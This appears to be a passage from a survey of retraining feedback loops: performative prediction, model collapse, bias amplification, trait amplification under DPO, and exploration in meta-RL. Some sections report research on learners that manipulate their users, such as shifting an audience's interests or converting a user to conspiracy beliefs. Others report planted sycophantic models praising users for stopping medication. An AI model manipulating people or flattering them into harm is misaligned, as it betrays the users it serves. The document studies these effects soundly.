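In the simplest form of retraining, each new model is the one that best fits the data its predecessor caused. In the coin example, starting from θ = 0, retraining gives 0.2, 0.24 and 0.248, and approaches the stable point at 0.25. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point whenever

ε < γ/M.

- ε is the *sensitivity* of the data to the model. If the parameters of two models lie a distance r apart, their data distributions differ by at most εr. The measure of difference is the earth mover's distance, the average distance one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other.
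- γ is the minimum curvature of the loss as the parameters vary. With a large γ, the loss rises steeply on either side of the best fit, so a small change in the data barely moves the best fit.
- M limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change when the data or the parameters change.

Each round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εM/γ. If this ratio is one half, ten rounds bring the model at least a thousand times closer to the stable point.

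Retraining can fail to converge if any of these conditions does not hold. Suppose people prevent an event if its forecast probability is at least ½, and the event happens otherwise. If a model predicts 0, the event happens, so the next model, trained on that outcome, predicts 1, and people prevent the event. The forecasts alternate forever, and each has the maximum squared error of 1. A constant forecast of ½ would have a squared error of 0.25.

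Such sudden changes are common when people act on a cutoff. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of public schools that offer extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a threshold. In Wisconsin, the actual graduation rate jumps at that threshold. Their later paper, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), calls the assumption of weak, smooth influence "patently false in practice".

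The alternating forecaster would do much better if it kept its old data. If it fits all past outcomes, as the greedy algorithm does, its forecast is their average. If the average is ½ or more, the next outcome is 0, which lowers it; otherwise the next outcome is 1, which raises it. The forecast therefore approaches ½, and its error approaches 0.25.

Farina and Perdomo prove a general version. Suppose any no-regret algorithm runs for T rounds, and each later prediction is made by a model chosen at random from those rounds. However people respond, the most that any single model could improve on this mixture, on the data the mixture causes, shrinks to zero as T grows. The greedy algorithm is no-regret when its predictions can vary continuously and its loss is squared error, but not when it has to choose between a few separate actions. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds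 and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, likewise found that reusing data from earlier rounds makes retraining converge on a broader class of problems, and faster in their experiments.

A single stable model is harder to obtain and may not exist, as with the alternating forecaster. Farina and Perdomo credit *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) with showing that, even when a stable model must exist, finding it can be as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium once εM/γ is clearly above 1.

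The number of deployments matters too, because a platform may collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but release only a few dozen models a year. Farina and Perdomo's newer method finds a stable mixture after about d · log(1/τ) deployments, where d is the number of parameters and τ is the permitted error. Earlier methods needed a number of deployments that grows as a power of 1/τ. Farina and Perdomo also prove that no method can do much better in the worst case when high accuracy is required. Their worst-case guarantee needs at least one deployment per parameter, so it is useful for a small credit-scoring model but not for a language model with billions of parameters.

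### Stable models with poor results

Perdomo and colleagues also limit how far apart a stable point and an optimum can be. The distance is at most

2Lε/γ,

where L is the fastest rate at which the loss changes as the data change. If L and ε are small, retraining therefore leads to a model close to the best one.

When L is large, the bound may not be useful. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) construct a problem in which retraining converges to the worst possible model. Their formulas fit a shop that chooses an advertising level θ between 0 and 10. Suppose advertising creates demand of z = 0.75θ, and the shop's profit is θz − θ²/2.

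A shop that takes last month's demand z as given will set its advertising θ equal to z, which is three quarters of last month's θ. If it starts at 10, it earns 25. It then cuts advertising to 7.5, expecting to earn about 28, but demand also falls and it earns only about 14. It keeps cutting, and both advertising and profit shrink toward zero. A shop that counted its effect on demand would see that its profit is θ²/4 and would keep advertising at 10.

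The convergence condition holds here, since ε = 0.75, γ = 1 and M = 1. But L is 10, so the distance bound is 15, which is larger than the whole range of advertising levels.

Less contrived cases can also be costly. Kabra and Patel (2024), in *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity*, study a model that predicts a single number. Each unit added to the prediction raises the average outcome by μ and its standard deviation by σ. If the prediction affects only the average, the stable point is also the optimum. Otherwise, the stable model's loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by a fraction

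σ²/(1 − μ)².

With μ = σ = 0.5, this fraction is 1, so retraining settles on a model with twice the lowest achievable loss. The model predicts the average correctly, but retraining doesn't account for how a lower prediction would make outcomes less variable.

Retraining on a limited sample also causes errors, even when the model doesn't affect the spread of outcomes. A sampling error in one round changes the next model, which changes the next outcomes, so part of the error carries over into the next round's data. Kabra and Patel show that if each round uses only N new observations, the average squared error ends up 1/(1 − μ²) times as large as that of an ordinary average of N observations. At μ = 0.9 this factor is about 5.3, and further rounds don't reduce the error. The error vanishes if the samples grow over time, or if a growing penalty keeps each model close to the last one.

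Kabra and Patel can also move the fixed point to the optimum by penalizing large predictions, but the right penalty depends on μ, σ and other quantities that the learner doesn't know. Miller and colleagues propose estimating the response and then choosing the best model given that response. The learner cannot estimate the response from one model's data, so it has to explore by deploying several models, some of which may look worse than the current one.

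### A stable signal under strong feedback

In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt asks what happens when a model's influence is strong. Let f(x) be the deployed prediction for an item x, such as the minutes people will spend watching a video. Hardt assumes that the average outcome is

αf*(x) + βf(x).

Here f* is the *stable signal*, the part of the outcome that does not depend on the model, such as the video's quality. The number α is the strength of this signal, and β is the strength of the feedback.

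The next model chooses a prediction a for each item to minimise the average of

(a − Y)² + δa²,

where Y is the outcome and δ ≥ 0 sets a penalty on large predictions, called *regularisation*. If m is the average outcome, the average of (a − Y)² equals (a − m)² plus a variance that does not depend on a. The slope of the whole expression is 2(a − m) + 2δa, which is zero at a = m/(1 + δ). Replacing m with the formula for the average outcome gives the update:

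next f = (αf* + βf)/(1 + δ).

At a fixed point, the next f equals the current one, so (1 + δ)f = αf* + βf, and therefore

f = αf*/(1 + δ − β).

Each round multiplies the distance from this point by |β|/(1 + δ), so retraining converges from every starting point if and only if |β| < 1 + δ. Suppose αf* = 1 and β = 1.5. Without regularisation, predictions that start at 0 go to 1, 2.5, 4.75 and keep growing without limit. With δ = 1, they settle at 2. The actual outcome is then 1 + 1.5 × 2 = 4, so regularisation stops the growth but leaves the predictions at half the true values.

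If α and β are the same for every item, and β is below 1 + δ, the fixed point is a positive multiple of f*, so the final ranking of the items agrees with the stable signal whatever the first model predicted. In Hardt's example, clicks on a platform depend 90% on the display ranking and 10% on quality. With β = 0.9, each round of retraining removes a tenth of the remaining error, so the error falls tenfold in about 22 rounds.

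### When the worse item wins

The ranking can come out wrong if some items respond more strongly to promotion than others. Suppose two videos have stable signals of 1.0 and 0.8, with α included in these figures, and feedback strengths of 0.2 and 0.6. Without regularisation, retraining from a first model that predicts zero for both gives:

| Round of retraining | Better video | Worse video |
|---|---|---|
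| 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 1.28 |
| 3 | 1.24 | 1.57 |
| Limit | 1.0/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25 | 0.8/(1 − 0.6) = 2.00 |

The first retrained model ranks the videos correctly, and every later one ranks them wrongly. In the limit, every prediction matches its outcome. The better video gets 1.0 + 0.2 × 1.25 = 1.25 minutes, and the worse one gets 0.8 + 0.6 × 2.00 = 2.00 minutes. Comparing predictions with outcomes would therefore not reveal that the ranking is wrong.

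Whether this does harm depends on the platform's goal. If the goal is watch time, the ranking is defensible, because the second video gains more from a prominent place. With the same prediction of 2.00, the first video would get only 1.4 minutes of watch time. If the platform uses watch time to measure quality, it has mistaken a video's response to promotion for its quality.

Hardt gives a formula for feedback that varies across items and notes that the stable point then need not lie in the direction of the stable signal. The paper's broader conclusion, that retraining preserves the ranking by the stable signal, therefore holds only if the feedback is equal across items or meets some other restriction.

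Regularisation corrects the ranking in this example only if the penalty δ is above 1.2. The predictions become 1.0/(0.8 + δ) and 0.8/(0.4 + δ), which are equal at δ = 1.2. At δ = 2 they are about 0.36 and 0.33, so the better video comes first, although both predictions are a third of the actual outcomes. The penalty needed for the right order is largely unrelated to the penalty needed for convergence, which is zero here. Hardt's alternative, rescaling all predictions to a fixed overall size after each round, converges under positive uniform feedback of any strength, but it still puts the worse video first in this example.

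The platform could instead calculate the feedback from its own history. The worse video's prediction rises by 0.80 in the first round and 0.48 in the second. Dividing the second rise by the first gives the video's feedback strength, 0.6. Subtracting 0.6 × 0.80 from the second prediction, 1.28, leaves the stable signal, 0.8. Hardt proves that two rounds are enough for this calculation if the response does not change over time.

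The calculation relies on changes in the predictions, which stop at the stable point. To separate quality from feedback after that, a platform that has discarded its earlier models would have to change a prediction deliberately and observe the result, just as the stuck seller has to change a price.

Hardt's theorems concern the stable signal, which is whatever part of the outcome the model does not affect. They do not cover whether following that signal benefits anyone. For clicks, the signal can include the appeal of a misleading headline as well as real quality.

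### Users who adapt to the system

Hardt assumes that users respond to a prediction by a fixed formula. Real users may also change how they approach a system once they learn how it behaves. In *Performative Prediction*, loan applicants adjust their records to suit a bank's model. The bank's optimum is then its Stackelberg strategy, the best model to announce given how applicants will respond.

*Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (2025) models how institutions, such as banks, and their applicants repeatedly adapt to each other. It finds that faster retraining can lead to a state in which unqualified applicants successfully game the system. Users of a recommender may also try to influence its future recommendations, for example by not clicking on something they like because they don't want more of it. According to *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (2023), data that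 a platform collects under one algorithm then misrepresent how its users would behave under another.

*Failure Modes in AI Retraining Dynamics* (Banihashem, Collina and colleagues, 2026) proves that retraining can go wrong even when users and an AI system want the same thing. In its model, users adapt strategically, their prompts do not fully reveal what they want, and the developer retrains greedily. In every instance of the model, there is a positive probability that the system settles on a poor outcome. In some instances, which do not depend on a rare coincidence of parameter values, the system ends up strictly worse than it began.

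Aligned goals do not always prevent the first problem. Suppose that 60% of an assistant's users want short answers and 40% want long ones, and that adding "in detail" to a prompt takes a little effort. If the assistant answers every prompt briefly, adding those words achieves nothing, so nobody does it. The assistant then gets no data from which to learn that people who write "in detail" want long answers. It keeps giving short answers to the 40% who want long ones, although both it and those users would be better off if they wrote "in detail" and got long answers.

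The same assistant could also start well and get worse. Suppose it initially gives long answers to prompts that say "in detail", so everyone gets what they want, but the first few long answers happen to contain mistakes. Users rate them poorly, and retraining switches these prompts to short answers. Users then notice that adding "in detail" no longer helps and stop doing it, so the assistant no longer receives the low ratings for short answers that would soon have reversed the change. The share of users who get what they want falls from 100% to 60%.

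Accurate estimates would prevent this decline. If users and assistant share the same goals and take turns adapting, a change that actually helps one side cannot lower their shared average reward. In the example, the decline begins when the assistant misjudges long answers after a few unlucky trials. It lasts because the users' sensible reaction removes the evidence that would correct the mistake.

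These failures are consistent with Hardt's theorem because they occur under different assumptions. Hardt assumes that every item keeps producing data, however low its prediction, and that each round supplies enough data to measure average outcomes exactly. A greedy system that faces adaptive users may stop receiving a certain kind of prompt, or may never try a certain kind of answer. The same problem would arise in Hardt's setting if a site displayed only the video with the highest prediction. The site would collect no more data about the others, and a decoy could keep it showing the wrong video. In Hardt's model, the learner also sees which item each outcome belongs to, but a system that answers prompts may be unable to distinguish between two users who want different things.

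The standards of success also differ. Hardt's theorem is about whether predictions align with the stable signal, while Banihashem and colleagues compare the reward that users and the system receive with the best they could achieve.

### Learners that count their influence

A learner that accounts for its influence can avoid a poor stable point, but it also has an incentive to change the people it serves, because some people are easier to predict or please than others. The optimal forecaster in the coin example similarly exaggerates its forecasts to make the outcomes more predictable.

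Krueger and colleagues distinguish between an incentive that exists and one a learner can discover. A recommender judged on the accuracy of its predictions would score better if unpredictable users left. If its training gives it no credit for their departure, this incentive stays *hidden*. A change to the training process can *reveal* the incentive, as happened in their prisoner's dilemma when an outer process copied successful agents.

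Krueger and colleagues also tested this with a simple prediction task. A learner forecasts two random numbers that both average zero, so the most accurate forecast for each is zero. But if its forecast for the second number exceeds 0.5, the first number becomes perfectly predictable in the next round. Such a forecast increases the average squared error by at least 0.25 now but eliminates the error on the first number later. Learners trained in the ordinary way made the most accurate forecasts. Learners trained with the outer process and a large population often sacrificed accuracy on the second number to make the first easier to predict.

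The researchers then simulated a news site. Showing users an article increased their interest in its topic, and users came back more often when the top article suited them. A small neural network learned to predict clicks. When an outer process selected the most accurate of 20 networks, accuracy improved faster, but the audience and its interests changed faster too, and the interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, the audience usually consisted of a single type of user.

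Krueger and colleagues built these effects on users into the simulation, so it cannot show how strong they are on real sites. It does show that selecting for accuracy can favour networks that change their audience, though this happened only among networks with an accuracy above 60%. Among less accurate networks, the outer process reduced the change.

A possible remedy is *context swapping*, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step. If a learner makes the next round easier, the benefit goes to whichever learner arrives next. In most of the simple tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour almost to the level seen in ordinary training. With ten learners and selection after every step, however, up to 20% of moves were still cooperative. Context swapping also did not work well on the simulated news site.

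*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies systems that can change what people want. In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a user named Bob. He values the first exposure at −100, but it makes him a believer, and he values each later exposure at +100. The system does better to leave him alone if there is only one round. Over three rounds, influencing him totals −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so a system that maximises his satisfaction as he feels it at the time will convert him, even though he did not want this beforehand.

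A proof of the general version covers cases where a person has two possible sets of preferences and cannot return to the first. If the system can earn a higher average reward after the person's preferences change than it can without changing them, every plan that is optimal over a long enough period changes them.

A myopic learner has no reason to make an investment of this kind, but it can still influence people in harmful ways. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which attracts more clicks now but makes users trust the site less later. A system that optimizes only for the next step always chooses clickbait, while one with a longer horizon can avoid it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. Shortening the horizon therefore removes some incentives to influence people, but it also makes the system ignore the delayed harm from other kinds of influence.

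Carroll and colleagues also compare eight objectives a designer might give such a system and find a flaw in each. For example, judging everything by a person's initial preferences can lock those preferences in, and can push someone who dreams of being a poet into a life they come to hate. Retraining on the person's latest preferences may not correct the error, because once Bob is converted, he will ask for more conspiracy theories and sincerely approve of them.

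The most cautious of the eight objectives allows a policy only if every possible version of the person would find it at least as good as the system doing nothing. This rules out converting Bob, but also any influence that one version of a person would welcome and another would reject. In Bob's case, the objective allows the system only to do nothing.

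## Experiments with learners trained on data they generated

The proofs about retraining had to assume how outcomes respond to a model. No such assumption is needed when a generative model trains on its own text or images, because its output is the next round's data. Researchers can therefore run this loop and measure its effects.

### How copying loses variety

Even a learner that only tries to copy its data ends up changing them. Suppose the model is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Draw n samples from it, fit a new normal distribution to them, draw n samples from the new one, and repeat. The maximum-likelihood fit sets the new variance to the samples' average squared distance from their own average x̄, and

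(1/n) Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)² = (1/n) Σᵢ (xᵢ − μ)² − (x̄ − μ)².

On the right, the first term averages σ². The second averages σ²/n, the variance of an average of n samples. The expected fitted variance is therefore σ²(n − 1)/n, and after t generations it is

σ² · ((n − 1)/n)ᵗ.

With 100 samples per generation, the expected variance falls by 1% each generation, so about 37% remains after 100 generations. About half of all runs end below 13%, but a few keep much more and raise the average.

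Dividing by n − 1 instead of n would keep the expected variance constant, but the variance in a typical run would still shrink because the errors multiply. For example, a 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99% of the original variance. The fitted mean also drifts randomly, with nothing to pull it back. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that this drift, not the lost variance, makes the expected distance from the original distribution grow without limit.

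Rare items can vanish. A phrase that occurs in one sentence in 1,000 has a 61% chance of being absent from a sample of 500 sentences. A model that copies the observed frequencies then gives the phrase a probability of zero, and no later sample can contain it. In much the same way, a greedy learner stops choosing a good arm after an unlucky first trial.

*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists three errors that build up over generations. They come from finite samples, from models that cannot express the true distribution, and from imperfect training. Only the first affects the normal distribution above, and larger samples reduce it. With a million samples per generation, the distribution would take about a million generations to lose the same share of the expected variance. The other two errors need not shrink as the samples grow.

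### Keeping human data

The experiments that made model collapse famous date from 2023. Schaeffer and colleagues describe one in which researchers fine-tuned a 125-million-parameter language model on Wikipedia text, then trained its successors only on generated text. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts real text, rose at first and then levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. Later models also wrote sentences that the first would never have produced.

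Developers rarely discard their old data like this. Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026), in *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?*, examined what the developers of Llama, GPT and Phi have published about their training data. They found that new versions reuse some old datasets and add new material. They therefore distinguish a *replace* regime, in which each generation trains only on the previous one's output, from an *accumulate* regime, in which developers keep all earlier data. In a third regime, which they consider the most realistic, developers train on a fixed-size sample of the accumulated data.

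The normal distribution shows how much this matters. Hold its variance at σ² and follow only the squared error of the fitted mean. Under replacement, every generation adds an independent error of σ²/n, so the total after t generations is tσ²/n. Under accumulation, the newest batch is only 1/t of the data, so its sampling error moves the fitted mean by only 1/t as much. The expected squared error is then

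(σ²/n) · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t²) < (π²/6) · σ²/n ≈ 1.64 σ²/n.

After 100 generations, the error is 100 times that of the first batch if each generation's data replace the earlier data. If the new data are added to the earlier data instead, the error is 1.64 times that of the first batch, even though human data then make up only 1% of the total. Vu and colleagues cite work that extends the factor π²/6 to other models.

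Suppose instead that developers discard old data but include a share h of fresh human data in every round. Kabra and Patel's result on retraining with small samples applies here, with 1 − h as the strength of the feedback, so the squared error settles at

1/(h(2 − h))

times that of an all-human sample of the same size. That is 1.3 times for a share of one half and about 50 times for a hundredth. A small human share therefore limits the error, but the limit may be too high to be useful. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) notes evidence that small, fixed shares of human data do not prevent collapse, and concludes that developers need more human data than earlier work implied.

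Models also train on each other's text. Vu and colleagues found, in theory and in experiments with language models, that this can teach a model concepts missing from its own data and can also make the models more alike on the tasks they share.

### Eight definitions of collapse

Whether these loops "collapse" depends on the definition. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in the 28 papers they read. Three concern the average error on real data, which may rise catastrophically, rise at all, or rise without limit. Four concern the shape of the distribution: its variance shrinks towards zero, separate clusters merge or disappear, rare cases disappear, or the model invents data unlike anything in the original. Under the eighth, a model collapses if additional data improve it at a different rate than real data would.

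These definitions conflict in the accumulate regime, where the error rises but levels off at 1.64 times its initial value. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) uses another standard, comparing the result with training on the same amount of natural data. The regime does badly by that standard, since 100 batches of human data would have cut the error to a hundredth of its initial value, and the accumulated mixture has more than 160 times that error.

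Researchers have disagreed about real results for this reason. In one case, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. One team called this collapse because the error had risen, while another called it evidence against collapse because the rise had stopped.

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the catastrophic scenarios depend on conditions that developers can easily avoid, but they regard the loss of rare cases as a real threat. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) raises a similar concern that models that write their own training instructions may gradually lose less common skills. Bounded error can also persist, since in the accumulate regime further rounds never bring it below that of the first human batch.

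### How far a bias can grow

Copying can also strengthen a pattern that is already in the data. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2023) gives the example of photographs of female health workers, two thirds of them nurses and one third doctors, with nothing in the pictures to tell them apart. A model that always picks the most likely label tags every new photograph "nurse". If people post enough of these photographs to double the dataset, the share labelled "nurse" rises from 67% to 83%. A model that samples its labels in the proportions it learned would keep the share at 67%. But sampling immediately lowers accuracy, because the sampled labels are right only 56% of the time, while always answering "nurse" is right 67% of the time.

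Taori and Hashimoto prove a limit on this growth. In each round, people label m new examples and the current model labels k. Let b be the bias of the training data, such as the excess share of nurses compared with human labels, and suppose that training adds at most δ to it. The model's bias is then at most b + δ, and the bias of the new data is at most

(b + δ) · k/(m + k).

This is larger than b only while b is below kδ/m, so the bias of the data cannot grow past that point. Adding δ gives the limit for the model:

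bias ≤ δ · (m + k)/m.

If δ is 1 percentage point, the limit is 2 points when people and the model label the same number of examples, and 10 points when the model labels nine times as many. Without new human labels, there is no limit. The theorem assumes that the model does not affect which photographs people take and that δ does not grow with the dataset.

In the experiments, the bias stayed within the bound for an image classifier trained on skewed labels. When a model labelled people's roles in pictures, δ was large from the start and gender bias rose quickly. Language models that completed prompts became more toxic and repetitive, particularly with beam search, which looks for the most probable text. Sampling was much more stable. Overfitting the language model stabilised beam search, because the most probable outputs of an overfitted model resemble samples from its training data.

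### Anchored and unanchored retraining

Many current systems filter their output before training on it. For example, a model writes proofs, a checker accepts the valid ones, and the model trains on those. Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, analyse a simplified version of this loop. If Q(x) is the probability of output x, the next generation's probability is proportional to

Q(x)^ρ · B(x)^(1−ρ) · exp(γ·s(x)), with ρ = 1/(1 + λ) and γ = η/(1 + λ).

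B is a fixed base distribution, such as the original model's. The score s(x) might be 1 for outputs that the checker has already accepted and 0 for others. η sets how strongly training reinforces accepted outputs, and λ sets how strongly it pulls the model back towards B.

Suppose a problem has two correct solutions, which the model finds equally likely at first, and the model writes one solution per round. It happens to write the first. With η = 1 and no anchoring (λ = 0), each further round divides the odds of the second solution by e ≈ 2.7. The probability that the model never writes it is

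1/(1 + e⁻¹) × 1/(1 + e⁻²) × 1/(1 + e⁻³) × … ≈ 0.60.

The model will probably never discover the second solution, even though every accepted solution was correct. With λ = ½, however, the pull towards B keeps the odds of the second solution from falling below e⁻², a probability of about 12%, so the model eventually writes it.

Avestimehr and colleagues prove this for any number of outputs. If the model starts at B and scores never differ by more than L, anchoring keeps every probability within a factor of e^(ηL/λ) of its base value. The base distribution acts like the stable signal in Hardt's theorem. It cannot supply an output that it never produces, and an output that it produces very rarely may take impractically long to appear.

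Anchoring does not correct the checker's mistakes either. Suppose half of all outputs are invalid, the checker wrongly accepts 1% of those, and 1% of all outputs are valid and new. Leaving out repeats, a third of the additions to the training set are then invalid. Once the learner has made the easy discoveries and only 0.1% of outputs are valid and new, the invalid share rises to five sixths with the same checker.

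The theorem describes probabilities directly and does not model how neural networks train. In a real network, training on one solution may also make similar solutions more likely.

### Seven planted traits

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested whether a behavioural tendency grows when each language model in a series trains on its predecessor's output. An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further.

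Each run began with a model fine-tuned on a small set of examples to give it one of seven traits: mystical bliss, bad and harmful advice ("misalignment"), hopelessness, superstitious belief in luck, sycophancy, pessimism about Nvidia's shares, or contempt for humanity. The models came from the Qwen 3 and Llama 3 families and had between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the answers to 12 questions per trait from 1 to 100. A run counted as amplification if the score at the fourth cycle or later was at least 15 points above that of the first model with the trait.

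The researchers compared three training methods. In supervised fine-tuning, each model learned to imitate its predecessor's answers to requests for advice. In the second, each model learned from free-form documents its predecessor wrote, as a stand-in for pretraining on web text. The third was DPO, which trains a model to prefer one answer to another. The researchers also varied whether each cycle started from the original model or the latest one.

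| Method | Each cycle starts from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on answers | Original model | Traits mostly persist or fade |
| Fine-tuning on documents | Original model | 12 of 270 runs amplify |
| Fine-tuning on documents | Latest model | No significant amplification |
| DPO | Latest model | Amplification across many settings, depending on the trait |
| DPO | Original model | Almost no amplification |

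Plain fine-tuning rarely amplified traits, and small changes in the setup could prevent it. Belief in luck grew when the researchers planted it with 24 examples and each cycle used 30 or 40 generated answers, but with 26 planted examples it fell almost to zero by the sixth cycle. Larger datasets preserved traits better but did not strengthen them, and in some runs the bliss trait held steady for 20 cycles.

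Roe and colleagues repeated some of the runs that had amplified a trait, using new random seeds. When they kept the same first model, 43 of 170 repeats amplified the trait again, mostly in runs where the trait was hopelessness. When they also retrained the first model, only one of 170 repeats did. This was partly because planting a trait was unreliable. For hopelessness, going from 14 examples to 16 raised the first model's score from about 5 to 40, so a retrained first model often lacked the trait altogether.

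Amplification usually damaged the text as well. One model scored near the maximum for belief in luck by repeating lucky emojis. Such a failure would be easy to notice, but some sycophantic models stayed fluent while praising users for stopping their medication or replacing surgery with essential oils.

### Why preferring one's own answers differs from copying them

In the DPO runs, the preferred answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original model. Continuing training from the latest model strengthened bliss and belief in luck a great deal, contempt for humanity moderately, and misalignment very little. The judge still rated most of the amplified models coherent, although in some runs their sentences became very short.

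Copying trains the learner to match how often the latest model does something. If 20% of that model's answers mention luck, a perfect copy will also mention luck in 20% of its answers, and an imperfect copy will usually mention it less often.

Training on preferences instead pushes the learner in one direction. Suppose the original model mentions luck in 5% of its answers and the latest model does so in 20%. When only one answer in a pair mentions luck, it is the preferred answer 83% of the time. DPO therefore raises the rate above 20% if it starts from the latest model. Once the rate reaches 40%, that figure rises to 93%, which strengthens the push toward mentioning luck.

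DPO's penalty does not stop this, because it measures distance from the model at the start of each cycle. When training continues from the latest model, that reference point moves too. Avestimehr and colleagues call this kind of retraining "unanchored".

Restarting from the original model restores the anchor but discards the progress of earlier cycles. Restarting prevented amplification of the trait in nearly every setting Roe and colleagues tried. The exception combined a constant learning rate with many pairs per cycle, and there the trait stopped growing after the second cycle.

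Restarting may protect less well when training is more intensive. The formula for DPO's ideal solution implies that a restarted model trained to completion would multiply the latest model's shift in log-odds by 1/β, where β is the strength of the penalty. Roe and colleagues used values of β between 0.025 and 0.4, so with full training the trait would grow in every cycle. Their standard runs trained only once on at most 160 pairs per cycle, so they probably stopped far short of that solution.

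The experiment simulated users who always prefer the newer model. Real users might tire of constant talk about luck, and training on their ratings would then tend to reduce it. The planted traits were also cruder than most habits a model acquires in ordinary training, and the largest models tested were smaller than today's leading ones.

The twelve questions also cover only some of the ways a trait can appear, and for the Nvidia trait the automated judge scored general caution instead of views on the shares. A slow rise of 10 points falls below the 15-point threshold, and a trait that starts above 85 cannot rise that far. The count of 12 runs in 270 therefore covers only large changes under these settings and is not an estimate of how often smaller drifts occur in commercial training. Roe and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which political bias grew when GPT-2, a much older model,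 was trained repeatedly on its own articles.

### Agents that learn not to explore

None of these learners had a reason to seek out missing data. An objective that counts future rewards gives a learner one, but that may not be enough. *First-Explore, then Exploit* (Norman and Clune, 2024) studied agents trained by *meta-reinforcement learning*. Such an agent plays several episodes in the same unfamiliar environment and remembers the earlier ones. Training over many environments rewards its total score across episodes, so an agent that explored in early episodes and used what it learned in later ones would do best.

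In the simplest test, one arm of a bandit always paid 0.5. The other arms paid 0 on average, but the best of them usually paid much more than 0.5. RL², a standard method, earned an average of 56 over 100 pulls. In four of its five training runs, the agent learned to pull only the safe arm and earned exactly 50. Posterior sampling, which needs no such training, earned 123.

Norman and Clune trace the failure to the start of training. An untrained agent cannot yet use what it discovers, so when it tries another arm it loses 0.5 on average and gains nothing later. Training therefore discourages exploration. An agent that has stopped exploring never finds a better arm, so it cannot learn to return to one, and exploration continues to look useless. The agent got stuck as a greedy learner would, even though its objective was not myopic.

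When the safe arm's reward was 0, the agent gave up no reward by trying other arms, and RL² did well. Raising the safe arm's reward made the agent perform worse.

The same thing happened in a grid with hidden rewards, each between −4 and 2. The average reward on a first visit is −1. One reward in three is positive, and these average 1, so if the agent returns only to the positive ones, each new location adds an average of only a third of a point to every later episode. Exploration therefore increases total reward only if the agent returns more than three times. Three standard methods ended with rewards near zero, and two of them rarely moved.

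Norman and Clune's method, First-Explore, trains two policies. The first earns reward only for its own performance in the current episode. The second earns credit when its exploration helps the first do better in the next episode. The agent combines them after training. It earned 128 in the bandit test and 2.0 in the grid, against 0.2 for the best standard method. But the exploring policy has no incentive to avoid harm, and Norman and Clune warn that a cooking robot trained this way might endanger people while trying out recipes.

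Later work on language models supports parts of this account. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that training on total reward can lead to greedy behaviour, and that leaving all but the last episode unrewarded mostly prevents it. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* (2026) found a similar change helpful in a multi-step search task. But rewarding every episode sometimes works. In *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026), models trained this way tried more new routes after a failure than models trained on single episodes. This fits Norman and Clune's explanation, because a model gives up little reward by trying another route when one has just failed.

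In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, Rentschler and Roberts (2025) found that an agent explored in a three-armed bandit even though its training objective was myopic, giving no weight to later episodes. They think its estimates varied so much when it had little experience that it behaved roughly like posterior sampling. Exploration disappeared when the agent had too little memory or when the same problem did not recur. But this agent trained on records of random actions, which already contained trials of every arm, and a learner that has to generate its own training data does not have that advantage.

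### Greedy algorithms on hundreds of datasets

In contextual bandits, varied contexts can give a greedy algorithm the data it needs. In *A Contextual Bandit Bake-off*, Bietti, Agarwal and Langford (2018) tested how often this happens with real data. They turned more than 500 labelled datasets, including medical records, gene data and text, into bandit problems. The algorithm saw an example, chose a label and learned only whether that label was right.

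The table compares the greedy algorithm with three that explore. RegCB takes the action with the best plausible result, and Cover-NU keeps several policies that favour different actions. Each entry is the number of datasets where the greedy algorithm did significantly better minus the number where it did significantly worse.

| Test | RegCB | Cover-NU | ε-greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 330 datasets, losses coded −1 and 0 | −7 | +10 | +54 |
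| Same datasets, losses coded 0 and 1 | −64 | −17 | +52 |
| 89 datasets with three or more labels, coded −1 and 0 | −5 | −6 | +18 |
| 530 datasets, coded −1 and 0, settings tuned for each | −30 | −93 | +58 |

The greedy algorithm came a close second to RegCB in the first test and beat ε-greedy in all four tests. Random exploration usually hurt performance more than it helped. But the ranking depended on details. Coding the same outcomes with different numbers widened the greedy algorithm's gap to RegCB from 7 datasets to 64. Tuning helped the other algorithms more, perhaps because the greedy one has fewer settings to tune.

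Most of the datasets were also easy tests of exploration, because 404 of the 525 with a single correct label per example had only two labels. If one label is right less than half the time, the other must be right more than half the time. But the greedy algorithm also stayed close to the best on datasets with three or more labels, so having only two labels does not explain all of its success. Bietti and colleagues suggest that varied contexts, random tie-breaking and noise in the learning process provided enough exploration.

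On some datasets the greedy algorithm failed badly. None of the datasets changed over time, so the comparison did not cover environments in which a bad action later becomes good. The greedy algorithm's records were also poor for evaluating other policies, because they mostly covered actions it already favoured. ε-greedy earned less reward, but its records were much better for this purpose.

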